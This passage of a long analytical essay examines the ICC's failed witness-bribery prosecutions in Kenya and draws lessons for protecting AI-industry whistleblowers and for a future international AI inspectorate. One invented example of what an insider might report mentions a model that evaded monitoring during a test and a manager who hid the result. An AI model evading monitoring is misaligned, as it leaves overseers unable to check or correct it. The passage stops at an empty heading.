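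The suspension outlasted the Ruto and Sang trial. Nation's *Court lifts order against Walter Barasa’s arrest* reported that the appeal judges lifted the suspension because Barasa's lawyer had failed to correct a document and sent a junior colleague to ask for more time. The government's lawyers wanted the appeal dismissed, but the judges let it continue so that Barasa would not lose his case because of his lawyer's mistakes. One of the judges was Philip Waki, who had led the official inquiry into the violence.

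The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal as premature on 26 August 2019, six years after the ICC issued its warrant. According to The Star's *WANTED AT THE HAGUE* (2019), the government argued that Kenya's duty to cooperate with the ICC was not negotiable. Litigation explains why the police did not arrest Barasa in 2014 or 2015, but not the delay since 2019, for which Kenya has given no public reason.

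### Philip Kipkoech Bett and the Kenyan ruling of 2017

The second warrant, of 10 March 2015, named Gicheru and Philip Kipkoech Bett. The ICC judge who issued it could have left the case to Kenya but, according to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in Kenya*, thought an effective prosecution there unlikely. The judge also cited the scale and organisation of the alleged scheme and the need to protect witnesses.

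The ICC reported that Kenyan police arrested both men in Nairobi on 30 July 2015. A court suspended the arrest order the same day and released each man on a bond of 500,000 shillings. The warrant became public on 10 September 2015, the day the Prosecution finished presenting its case against Ruto and Sang. By then the warrant could no longer deter anyone from approaching prosecution witnesses in that trial.

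Two years later the High Court considered whether to surrender the two men. Bett's lawyer complained that the warrant did not set out the evidence against his client, according to International Justice Monitor's *Kenyan Challenges ICC Arrest Warrant Against Him* (2017). He also argued that Kenyan courts could try the offences, and that Kenya's prosecutors had accepted the warrant without examining it. Bett said he did not have the money to bribe anyone, as The Standard's *the big return of icc ghosts* reported.

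On 16 November 2017 Judge Luka Kimaru refused to surrender either man and cancelled the Kenyan arrest warrant. International Justice Monitor's *Kenyan Judge Says ICC Erred in Issuing Arrest Warrant for Two Kenyans* (2018) gives his reasons. He called the ICC judge's doubts about a Kenyan prosecution "speculative", because nobody at the ICC had asked Kenya whether it would prosecute. He thought it unconstitutional to surrender people without showing them the evidence. He also inferred from a request to search the two men's properties that ICC prosecutors were still building their case. He criticised Kenyan officials for applying to execute the warrant instead of asserting Kenya's right to try the case first.

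Kimaru and Mwongo, who sat in the same court, disagreed on whether the ICC had to consult Kenya. Mwongo was right about the ICC's rules, which say that the ICC "may" consult a state before it takes an Article 70 case. Kimaru's point about evidence is stronger, since a person facing transfer to a foreign court has good reason to want to see the evidence against them. But his preferred alternative was mostly theoretical, because he cited no Kenyan investigation of the alleged bribery, and by late 2017 Kenya had known of the allegations for more than two years.

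Kimaru also told the government to take no further steps to surrender the men until it complied with his orders. Gicheru later went to The Hague voluntarily, but Bett did not. On 11 December 2020 Alapini-Gansou separated their cases so that Gicheru's could proceed. Bett's case remained with different pre-trial judges and cannot go to trial without him.

### Gicheru in The Hague

Gicheru surrendered to the Dutch authorities on 2 November 2020, three years after Kimaru had ruled in his favour. He apparently wanted to clear his name, according to JusticeInfo's *Gicheru dead, the mysteries of ICC's Kenya case*. He appeared before Alapini-Gansou four days later. On 29 January 2021 she granted him interim release, and on 1 February he returned to Kenya under conditions restricting his liberty.

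The release is easy to understand, because a man who has surrendered voluntarily is less likely to flee. It also returned someone accused of corrupting witnesses to the country where he had allegedly done it, and meant the ICC would have to rely on Kenya if he broke the conditions of his release.

On 15 July 2021, Alapini-Gansou confirmed all eight counts, one for each witness or potential witness. She accepted that Gicheru could be responsible as a co-perpetrator who had joined others in a common plan. She also left open lesser forms of participation as alternatives, so the trial judge could still convict him of helping with the bribery if not satisfied that he had led it.

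### Witnesses decline again

The Prosecution needed testimony from some of the people it accused Gicheru of bribing not to testify. It had to drop one witness before the trial, and the judge admitted documents from another who was unwilling to take part, according to The Standard's *Witnesses now decline to testify against lawyer Paul Gicheru at the ICC*.

P-0495 caused particular difficulty because prosecutors had lost touch with him for seven years after he disowned his statement in 2014. In October 2021 they asked the trial judge, Miatta Maria Samba, to admit one of his old interviews in place of testimony. He contacted them soon afterwards and gave a new interview, in which he largely repeated what he had said in 2014. His lawyer thought he was "unlikely" to testify against Gicheru.

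Samba rejected the request on 14 December in the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the Prosecution’s Request to Admit Prior Recorded Testimony* (2021). She agreed with the Prosecution that the Rule 68 provision on interference applied in Article 70 cases, but she considered it a last resort, and prosecutors had not asked for a summons. They had argued that a summons would be useless because P-0495 would withhold the important facts again. Samba replied that a witness who recants in one trial will not necessarily do so in another.

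Her reading fits the rule, which applies only if a witness has failed to appear or give evidence in the case at hand. The Prosecution's pessimism was understandable, since it had spent much of 2014 obtaining summonses for witnesses who then recanted. But a summons would at least have let Gicheru's lawyer question P-0495, and a second refusal would have strengthened the request.

### The trial and the defence

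The trial opened on 15 February 2022, and the eight prosecution witnesses finished testifying on 24 March, according to the International Criminal Court's *The Prosecutor v. Paul Gicheru*. The witnesses included P-0613, P-0341 and P-0274, three of the people Gicheru had allegedly tried to influence. In its closing argument, the Prosecution also relied on a recorded interview with P-0397, who was absent.

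On 25 April the defence announced that it would call no witnesses. It relied instead on the Prosecution's documents and its witnesses' testimony. An accused does not have to prove anything, and defence lawyers may choose to call no one if they think the other side's witnesses have damaged their own credibility. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor told Samba that the defence had offered no innocent explanation for the evidence, and described the defence theory as far as prosecutors could make it out.

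Gicheru had told Kenya's High Court that he acted as an advocate and could not be guilty of a crime unless he had breached his duties as one. He also said that ICC prosecutors had threatened to charge him with interference unless he persuaded a client to withdraw an affidavit taking back the client's statement to the Prosecution. Kimaru considered the allegation serious and criticised the government for not looking into it, but no court has found that prosecutors made such a threat.

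A lawyer may help a witness who wants to correct a false statement. If Gicheru did only that, the Prosecution was trying to punish him for ordinary legal work. But it also alleged, among other things, that he negotiated prices and handed over cash. His defence based on professional duties therefore answers the charges only if those accounts of payment are false.

Tom Maliti, a journalist who followed the Kenya trials for years, told JusticeInfo that witnesses had testified that recruiters told them the money came from Ruto through Gicheru. Maliti thought prosecutors had nevertheless avoided using the trial to portray Ruto badly, because doing so would have served no political purpose. Gicheru's lawyer, Michael Karnavas, accepted that a conviction might have had consequences for Ruto, but stressed that he was not saying Ruto had been involved.

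The lawyers made their closing statements on 27 June 2022, and Samba began writing her judgment.

### A death before judgment

Gicheru died at his home in Nairobi on 26 September 2022, less than two weeks after Ruto's inauguration as president. He had eaten at a restaurant with his son, who suffered abdominal pains and recovered. Human Rights Watch cited media reports that the first post-mortem results did not establish a cause of death, and called for a prompt and transparent investigation, with help from the ICC where appropriate.

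People who knew the case disagreed about whether the death was suspicious. Karnavas found the timing odd and suspected foul play. He told JusticeInfo that the authorities had tested food samples, but that he did not know the toxicology results or the contents of the autopsy report. Maliti said that the police had given contradictory information at first, but he saw no obvious sign that the death was unnatural. The Gicheru family's lawyer did not consider it suspicious. Geoffrey Lugano of Kenyatta University thought the cause remained vague and placed the death in "a pattern of mysterious deaths" that included Meshack Yebei's murder, though nobody has shown that the two deaths are connected.

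Kenya officially confirmed Gicheru's death to the ICC on 13 October, and Samba ended the case the next day. According to the court's *ICC terminates proceedings against Paul Gicheru* (2022), it has no jurisdiction over a dead person. This was plainly correct, because a guilty verdict would have condemned a man who could no longer appeal or instruct a lawyer.

After the trial ended with Paul Gicheru's death, Sluiter and Hamilton (2022) argued in *Why the ICC’s termination of proceedings against deceased Kenyan defendant Paul Gicheru* for an independent ICC inquiry into how he died. Göran Sluiter had represented witnesses in the Ruto case. The court's regulations allow its presidency to order an inquiry when someone dies in detention. Gicheru was at home, but Sluiter and Hamilton suggested that his release had only suspended his detention, because he was still under the court's restrictions.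 They pointed out that prosecutors at the tribunal for Cambodia had to establish how a defendant died even if he was outside its detention centre.

They doubted that a purely Kenyan investigation into Gicheru's death would be enough. Kenya had never tried anyone for Yebei's murder, and its new president, William Ruto, might have benefited from Gicheru's death. They gave these as reasons for an outside inquiry, not as evidence that Ruto was involved.

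If the inquiry had found that Gicheru was murdered, the ICC would have struggled to prosecute the killing, because Article 70 protects witnesses and does not mention defendants. Sluiter and Hamilton proposed a test borrowed from Dutch law, which would treat Gicheru as a witness if there had been a reasonable chance that he would give a statement, for example against Ruto. But nobody has publicly shown that he was cooperating with prosecutors, and he had just contested the charges through a whole trial. They also proposed amending the treaty to cover attacks on defendants, lawyers and court staff, with a maximum sentence above five years. This proposal is sounder, but it would need the agreement of many states and would come too late to cover Gicheru's death.

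Karnavas asked for less, saying that he had expected the Prosecution to send someone to the autopsy and request the investigation reports, and that it had done neither. The court could have made both requests under Kenya's general duty to cooperate, without deciding whether Gicheru was a detainee or a witness. Kenya might have refused, but the court would at least have had a record of asking. Not trying was a poor decision, given that Gicheru was in Kenya on the court's terms and that an earlier figure in the same alleged scheme had been murdered.

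The Prosecution still has the evidence from the trial. Sluiter and Hamilton suggested that it could help revive the case against Ruto, where the broader version of Rule 68 would apply from the first day of a new trial. It could also support bribery charges against other people, although the ICC's rules set a five-year time limit for Article 70 offences unless an investigation or prosecution begins within that period. But the trial ended without a judgment, so no judge has decided which of its witnesses told the truth.

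### Whether the Prosecution acted too late

The external experts who reviewed the Kenya cases also criticised the Prosecution for "delaying comprehensive Article 70 investigations until too late in the process", as International Justice Monitor reported.

Luis Moreno Ocampo, who left office in June 2012, replied that nobody seemed to have told the experts about his office's requests to arrest people suspected of interference. He declined to judge what happened after he left. His answer may be true, but the earliest public warrant in the Kenya cases came more than a year after his departure. If he did ask for arrests over Kenya, the judges either refused or kept the result secret.

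The dates support the experts. Investigators had P-0397's account and his recorded calls by January 2014, but the warrant for Gicheru came fourteen months later. In the meantime P-0495 and P-0516 disowned their statements in court.

Investigators had some reasons to wait. If they had arrested Gicheru too early, everyone else in the alleged scheme would have known to destroy evidence, and the arrest might have exposed P-0397 as the source. According to Journalists for Justice, Bensouda also said that her office could not afford Article 70 investigations in every country where it worked, and suggested asking states to prosecute some of the offences themselves. The Open Society Justice Initiative found allegations of interference in at least eight of the nine cases on international crimes that had reached trial by July 2016, but the Prosecution had brought charges in connection with only two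 of them.

Asking states for help makes sense when the local police are independent of the suspects, but in Kenya it would have meant asking Ruto's government to investigate people accused of bribing witnesses for him. An earlier ICC investigation would have had a better chance of protecting the trial, because even one public arrest in the summer of 2013 could have made recruiters more cautious. But Kenya would still have had to make the arrest. The warrant for Barasa was early enough to have some effect, but he is still free.

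### Why the Bemba case ended in convictions

The ICC has convicted people of corrupting witnesses. On 19 October 2016, it found Bemba and four associates guilty over a plan to influence 14 of his 34 defence witnesses. The bribery took place while Bemba was on trial for crimes in the Central African Republic. One of the associates was his lead lawyer, who was well placed to tell witnesses what to say. Appeals judges upheld the convictions for corrupt influence in 2018.

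| | Bemba and his associates | Gicheru |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Called by the defence, and paid or coached to lie | Called or considered by the Prosecution, and allegedly paid or threatened to withdraw |
| Telephone evidence | Intercepted calls and recordings from the ICC detention centre | Calls that witnesses recorded for investigators, and messages |
| Evidence of payment | Money transfer records | Mainly accounts of cash payments, with some bank records |
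| Arrests | Within days of the warrants | Brief arrest in Kenya in 2015; voluntary surrender in 2020 |
| Result | Five convictions | No verdict |

The evidence against Bemba was much better. He was in the court's detention centre, where staff could record his telephone calls. Dutch and Belgian authorities intercepted calls by members of his defence team, and records of Western Union transfers showed who had sent money to whom. Judges could hear the accused discussing what witnesses should say, so they did not have to rely on witnesses who had already lied.

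The Kenyan accused were free, and the alleged bribery took place in a country whose government was slow to hand over telephone data. Gicheru allegedly paid in cash, so even P-0397's bank statement could not show where the money came from. Kenyan police seized material from Gicheru and Bett when they arrested them, but by then the alleged payments were two years old and it was too late to intercept the conversations arranging them.

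Better records might have settled whether anyone above Gicheru was involved. In the Bemba case, the recordings included Bemba himself, who stood to gain from the bribery. In Kenya, an intercept could have confirmed what participants said about Ruto or shown that they were using his name without permission.

The Kenyan prosecutions ended without convictions more because the court struggled to get suspects into custody than because it lacked intercepts and bank records. Judges found the evidence against Gicheru strong enough for a trial, but he died before they reached a verdict. Barasa and Bett have never appeared in The Hague, and even perfect recordings of their conversations would not have brought them there. By contrast, Bemba was already in custody, and authorities in Belgium, the Netherlands, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo arrested the other four within days of the ICC's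 request. If Gicheru had come to court as quickly, he could have had a verdict years before he died.

### A Prosecutor who had defended Ruto

Karim Khan, who had led Ruto's defence, became ICC Prosecutor in June 2021, a month before Judge Alapini-Gansou confirmed the charges against Gicheru. He could not fairly supervise a case about bribery that had allegedly benefited his former client.

Khan withdrew from the Gicheru case. An order of 29 June 2021 specified that he could not see confidential filings or evidence, or take part in any discussion or decision about the case, and that a deputy prosecutor would act in his place. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameen Khan was responsible for the case by the time the Prosecution filed its closing argument.

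Sluiter and Hamilton thought the order did not go far enough. It covered only Gicheru, so it left unclear who would decide whether to reopen the Ruto case or what to do if Kenya arrested Barasa or Bett. Khan also kept control of the office's budget and staff. He could have cut funding for the Kenyan investigation without opening a Gicheru file, and a suspicious observer could not have told this from a routine budget cut. They asked him to hand every strategic decision on Kenya, including spending, to his deputies.

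By November 2023, Khan had withdrawn from all the Kenya cases, and the deputy prosecutor announced the end of the main investigation. No evidence has emerged that Khan influenced that decision or the Gicheru trial. The arrangement still had a weakness, because his deputies worked under him and his former client stood to gain if they did nothing.

The court's member states suspended Khan in June 2026, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026), and removed him as prosecutor on 24 July by secret ballot, with 82 of 125 states in favour. The case concerned alleged sexual misconduct towards a member of his staff and was unrelated to Kenya. He denied the allegations, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026). His two deputies, Nazhat Shameen Khan and Mame Mandiaye Niang, continued to lead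 the office, according to So's *International Criminal Court’s chief prosecutor pushed out over misconduct claims* (2026). His departure removed the conflict of interest, but the Kenyan investigation had already been closed for more than two and a half years.

### The two remaining warrants

The warrants for Barasa and Bett, who both remain at large, stayed in force after the main investigation closed. According to allAfrica, the ICC said in its report to the member states in late 2025 that it was still monitoring developments in Kenya and pursuing both men.

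Barasa lost his last known appeal in Kenya in 2019, and the government has told Kenyan courts that it must cooperate. Kimaru's ruling still favours Bett, however, so the government would probably have to satisfy or overturn it before surrendering him. Ruto, as president, leads the government that would have to surrender both men.

Maliti told JusticeInfo that neither man was under pressure to clear his name. They can live in Kenya without answering the charges, and Gicheru's experience gives them little reason to follow him to The Hague. If one of them did surrender, prosecutors would ask witnesses to describe telephone calls and meetings from 2013, and some of those witnesses have already changed their accounts more than once.

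## What the Kenya cases imply for protecting AI insiders

The Kenyan witnesses' safety depended partly on a government led by the men they accused. People who work in artificial intelligence (AI) could one day face a similar problem. An AI insider is an employee, contractor or evaluator with non-public knowledge of what an AI developer is doing. An insider might learn that a company is training a model in secret, or that it left a bad test result out of a safety report. If the company's government supports the project, an insider who reports it to an outside body may have to fear the state as well as the employer.

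### Current legal protection

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares laws and proposals on advanced AI, most of which include whistleblower protections. These protections deal mainly with retaliation at work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

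The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Courts can block retaliation while the case continues, and an order blocking it stays in force during an appeal.

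These rules are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who runs the computers may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of the act. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nevertheless credited SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

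The European Union has made anonymous reporting easier. In late November 2025, it opened a channel for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers to report to its AI Office (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can send documents to a secure inbox and answer investigators' follow-up questions while remaining anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

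The EU opened its channel for reports about the AI Act before it gave legal protection to the people who use it. Its whistleblower directive has covered these reports only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, advises that the protection applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract could use the channel, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company fired her.

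U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. It covers reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Workers who won their cases would get their jobs back, with double back pay and damages, and no contract could waive these rights.

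*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but identifies important gaps. The bill may not cover researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models under a partnership, because the company neither employs nor pays them. An earlier law on corporate fraud had a similar gap, and the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. The gap for AI evaluators may soon affect more people, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

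Broader AI safety bills have been less consistent about protecting whistleblowers. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, summarizes a June 2026 proposal that puts whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as transparency and independent verification. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, had no avenue for whistleblowers to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that employees could have used the bill's incident channel, which was open to the public, but would have had no job protection afterwards.

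By December, Congress had three serious bills before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, but does not mention whistleblowers. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so some insiders would work for the state.

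| Law or bill | Position in late 2026 | Who may receive a report | Retaliation covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law in California | State Attorney General, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | By the developer |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 | EU AI Office, national authorities, employer | In a work-related context |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | By the employer |
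| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Government incident channel | None |

### Reporting on one's own government

The EU directive comes closest to protecting insiders from their own state. It shields people from liability for making a protected report, and the AI Office does not belong to any one national government. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so its protection is weakest for secret government work.

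The American measures offer less protection. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California officials may also forward an employee's report to the federal government. They must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the act does not list the employee's identity among these considerations. An insider who reports concerns about a federal project to California could therefore have the report passed to the federal government.

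The Senate bill restricts employers but not police, prosecutors or immigration officials, and it protects only "lawful" acts. An insider who broke a secrecy law to make a report would probably not be protected, though no court has interpreted the bill.

Protecting insiders matters for proposed international agreements on AI. An AI inspectorate would be an international body that checks whether states and companies keep such an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers among ten ways to detect secret training or data centres, and groups whistleblowing with methods that need little or no access from the suspected state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches to verification, three of which rely on personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes.

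Wasil and colleagues' grouping is right about how information gets out, since someone can send inspectors a message even if the state does not admit them. The Kenya cases suggest that it is less accurate about what happens to the source. A state can still question the source's relatives, refuse to investigate threats and decide whether to arrest the people who made them. No AI inspectorate exists yet, so any lesson from Kenya for one is an inference.

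### A lead instead of a witness

An inspectorate would have a large advantage over the ICC, which, as a criminal court, must eventually name its witnesses to the defence. It could treat an insider's report as a lead, inspect the site or demand the records, and base its conclusions on what it found. It might never need to name the source or even know who it was.

In the Ruto and Sang case, several witnesses recanted, and the Prosecution could not replace their evidence. Bribing an AI insider to withdraw a report would be less useful if the report had already led inspectors to the company's computing records, because withdrawing it would not change those records.

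Checking each report independently also protects the accused, because a rival company or hostile government could invent a violation, and an honest insider could mistake permitted work for one. Prosecutors in the Kenya cases could not independently check the accounts of some key insiders. An inspectorate should also find out whether people who made matching reports had talked to one another.

An inspectorate needs records to corroborate what an insider says. In the Kenyatta case, the government controlled the records, and the court's remedy for non-cooperation came far too late to help the prosecution. An inspectorate that had to negotiate for every document might be left with only the insider's word, and the accused state could then reasonably argue that it should be told who the insider was. An agreement that settles in advance what inspectors may see, and how quickly, would protect sources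 as well as improve inspections.

An inspectorate's promise of anonymity also has to hold up in later legal proceedings. If a national prosecutor charged a company executive over the same conduct, the defence might ask to call the source as a witness. Before accepting reports, the inspectorate would need to decide whether it could ever hand over a source's name, and tell sources what it had decided.

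### How details identify a source

Few people may know about a particular training run, in which a company uses many computer chips to build a model. Leaving the source's name out of a report might therefore do little to hide who wrote it. Suppose 600 people at a company know that a large run is under way, and an insider reports it with four further details. The numbers below are invented.

| Detail in the report | Share of the remaining group who knew it | Possible sources left |
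|---|---|---|
| A large training run is under way | Everyone | 600 |
| It uses a particular data centre | One in three | 200 |
| It passed the agreed size limit on a certain date | One in four | 50 |
| The model evaded monitoring during a test | One in five | 10 |
| At a meeting, a manager told staff to leave out the result | One in two | 5 |

None of the four added details includes a name, but together they narrow the group from 600 people to five. Identifying one person out of 600 takes just over nine yes-or-no questions if each answer halves the group, and the four details provide almost as much information as seven of those answers.

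Specific details in an insider's report can reveal who wrote it, and the most specific are the riskiest. Mentioning a meeting that only five people attended would point to those five, even if the report left out everything else. Witness P-0536 faced a similar problem in The Hague, where a screen and a distorted voice could not hide the facts of her story.

The company might then need only one more clue to identify the source, such as that two of the five opened the test results that week, or that one had already complained to a manager. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal process, but few people could have written an anonymous complaint about a meeting of five. An insider who raises a problem internally first, as many employers would prefer, may become the obvious suspect when an outside body learns of it.

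The five would not necessarily be safe even if the company did not know which of them was responsible. It could move them all to other work or dismiss the wrong person.

An inspectorate could reduce this risk by acting on the least specific information that justifies an inspection. In the example, it could visit the data centre because of a fact that 200 people knew. If inspectors then found the size of the run and the test result in the company's records, their report could cite those records. But there might be no record of what the manager said at the meeting, so the inspectorate might have to expose its source to prove that the company had deliberately hidden the result. It should be willing to accept a weaker finding instead.

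The timing of an inspection can also suggest that an insider has talked. Suppose inspectors make twelve visits a year, ten chosen at random and two prompted by insiders. A company that knows nothing else should put the chance that an insider prompted any given visit at one in six. A company with something to hide will suspect a tip more strongly, especially if the inspectors go straight to the right server room. To protect the insider, inspectors would also need to examine rooms and request records that do not interest them, which makes inspections slower and more expensive.

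### Company records and early evidence

The alleged recruiters in Kenya found witnesses through friends and former intermediaries. An AI company might be able to find a source without asking anyone, by checking who had opened a document, copied a file or entered a building. A government helping the company might add telephone and travel records. An insider would therefore have to make first contact with an inspectorate without using the employer's computers or accounts.

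Some insiders will want advice before they decide whether to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service that lets them consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. That could stop a mistaken report before it puts anyone at risk. Insiders could also learn which facts an investigator would need and which would only help the company identify the source.

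Logs that expose an insider can also corroborate the insider's claims, because a record of who opened a test result is evidence that the result existed. But companies may overwrite logs or delete old versions of a model, so an inspectorate that waits for a dispute may find the evidence gone. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from the documents they must publish. An international agreement would need a much wider duty that covered training and test records.

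A company could help preserve evidence before an inspection by regularly sending the inspectorate cryptographic hashes of its training logs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes would not reveal the logs, but inspectors who later obtained the logs could use the hashes to check that they were the same files. This would not show that the logs were true when the company recorded them, and it would not recover a deleted log, although the company would have to explain why a file was missing.

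The inspectorate should also record an insider's full account before anyone has had time to threaten or bribe them. A separate office could keep the recording sealed and open it only with the insider's consent or, if the insider died or disappeared, under conditions agreed beforehand. This would reduce the incentive to silence the insider.

Such an archive would be an obvious target for hackers and intelligence services. The EU AI Office keeps case files for ten years after closure, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. This helps investigators return to a case, but the files have to remain secure throughout. An inspectorate that does not need a source's name would do better not to collect it.

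### Family, visas and secrecy

AI insiders, like the relocated Kenyan witnesses, could be pressured through their relatives, particularly if they work in one country and have parents or siblings in another. The first country controls their right to stay, and the second may be able to put pressure on their family.

Gitau and colleagues point out that many workers at frontier AI companies are in the United States on temporary visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so losing a job can mean losing the right to remain in the country. They propose counting it as retaliation when an employer withdraws sponsorship because of a report. The Department of Homeland Security would then let the worker stay and work for up to two years, and could renew that permission while a complaint was pending.

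This would be useful protection against a company. It would be much less reliable if the insider had reported on a project supported by the United States government, which would decide who received the protection. Such an insider would need permission to live in another country before reporting.

The EU directive protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation in a work-related context, for instance because they work for the same company. It was not designed to protect a source's parent in another country from a visit by the police. An inspectorate could ask sources which relatives might be at risk and include them in its plans, but it could not protect everyone a determined government might threaten.

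Secrecy law is a more direct obstacle. A state that runs a secret AI project can classify information about the project and prosecute anyone who discloses it. Even Gitau and colleagues, who want to protect some disclosures to the public, would exclude classified information. That exclusion makes sense for public disclosures, which could reveal dangerous technical details to everyone. A confidential report to inspectors with security clearance would not expose those details to the public, and an agreement on AI could require its members to make such reports lawful.

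Treaty members would have to change their own laws before any dispute began, so that an insider does not have to be the test case for whether the treaty overrides a secrecy law. Kenya had adopted much of the Rome Statute into national law, yet its judges still disagreed about what the ICC had to do before Kenya could surrender a suspect.

### Paying for silence

According to P-0397, Gicheru agreed to pay him about €45,000 to withdraw. AI companies can put far more money at stake without breaking the law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

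A severance agreement can induce witnesses to stay silent even if the employer doesn't know who they are, whereas a briber has to identify them first. The employer can put the same terms in everyone's contract years before anyone sees something worth reporting. Such an agreement is still different from a bribe to lie to a court, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets.

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median annual pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. That equity, worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, may be hard to sell or may depend on staying with the company. The Senate bill provides double back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly, because a worker cannot be sure how courts would treat unvested shares.

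They also want to prohibit agreements that discourage people from making protected reports, even if no court would enforce them. This matters because an employee who wrongly believes that a contract forbids a report may never consult a lawyer. SB 53 already forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the recipients it lists, but those would not include an international inspectorate. Any international agreement that relied on insiders would have to add it.

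An inspectorate could offer to replace insiders' lost income or pay them a reward. Khan's complaint about relocation benefits in the Kenya cases would apply to these payments too, since people may invent stories for money. That danger is smaller if payment depends on inspectors confirming the violation from other evidence. Rewards would still encourage some insiders to wait until a violation became more serious and the reward larger, so promptly covering their legal and living costs should take priority.

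### Somewhere to go

An AI inspectorate might need to relocate fewer people than the ICC, which struggled to find host countries. But it would have to find hosts before a source was exposed, so it would need standing agreements with several countries, covering residence, work, schooling and relatives.

Many AI insiders have skills that employers abroad want, so they are less likely than a poor witness from a Kenyan village to depend on the inspectorate for the rest of their lives. But a country that gives refuge to a leading researcher may gain knowledge that its own AI companies can use, and the accused state could then plausibly describe the researcher as a defector or spy.

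Countries without a major AI developer would therefore make better hosts. The inspectorate might also have to temporarily limit what a relocated source could work on and pay them for the lost income. This would be a heavy restriction on someone who had done nothing wrong, but without it, governments might reject any report from a person who later moved to a rival.

Relocation would be the wrong choice for most insiders, because their employer would learn from the move who made the report. If the inspectorate has kept a source anonymous, that person may be safer staying at work and behaving normally.

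### Penalties that do not depend on the accused state

Retaliation is hard to prove even in an ordinary employment dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. No public finding has established who was right.

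Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. The presumption would help only if the employer knew, or might have known, about the report. An insider who had stayed anonymous would have to decide whether to reveal the report to claim protection. Under the Senate bill, the Labor Department would notify the employer of a retaliation complaint, so filing one could identify the insider.

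They would also add fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, and prison sentences for individuals who deliberately retaliate. SB 53's civil fines of up to $1 million cover failures such as not reporting an incident, but not retaliation. Larger penalties would make companies more careful, but they would all still depend on American officials and courts, which would be a weakness if the American government wanted the report suppressed.

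The ICC could issue orders against Barasa and Bett but needed their own state, Kenya, to carry them out. Many AI companies are more exposed to foreign pressure than those two men were, because they have customers, offices or suppliers in other countries. Members of an AI agreement could promise to fine any company operating in their territory that punishes an inspectorate's source, even if the punishment happens elsewhere. They could also give the company access to chips or government contracts only if it leaves sources alone. For this to be fair, a body independent of the inspectorate would have to decide whether retaliation had occurred.

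A state-run project may have no foreign customers to lose, so the better response there might be a rule that gives inspectors wider access whenever someone seriously interferes with a source, without requiring them to prove who ordered it. The rule would follow part of Judge Eboe-Osuji's reasoning in the Ruto and Sang case, that the accused should not gain from interference even when nobody has connected them with it. Extra inspections would also burden an innocent party much less than the threat of a second criminal trial.

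Such a rule could tempt people to fake threats in order to force an inspection. Inspectors would need some evidence of interference, and they should limit the extra access to what the source had reported. They would also have to act much faster than the ICC did against the people accused of corrupting Kenyan witnesses.

### Where the comparison is weak

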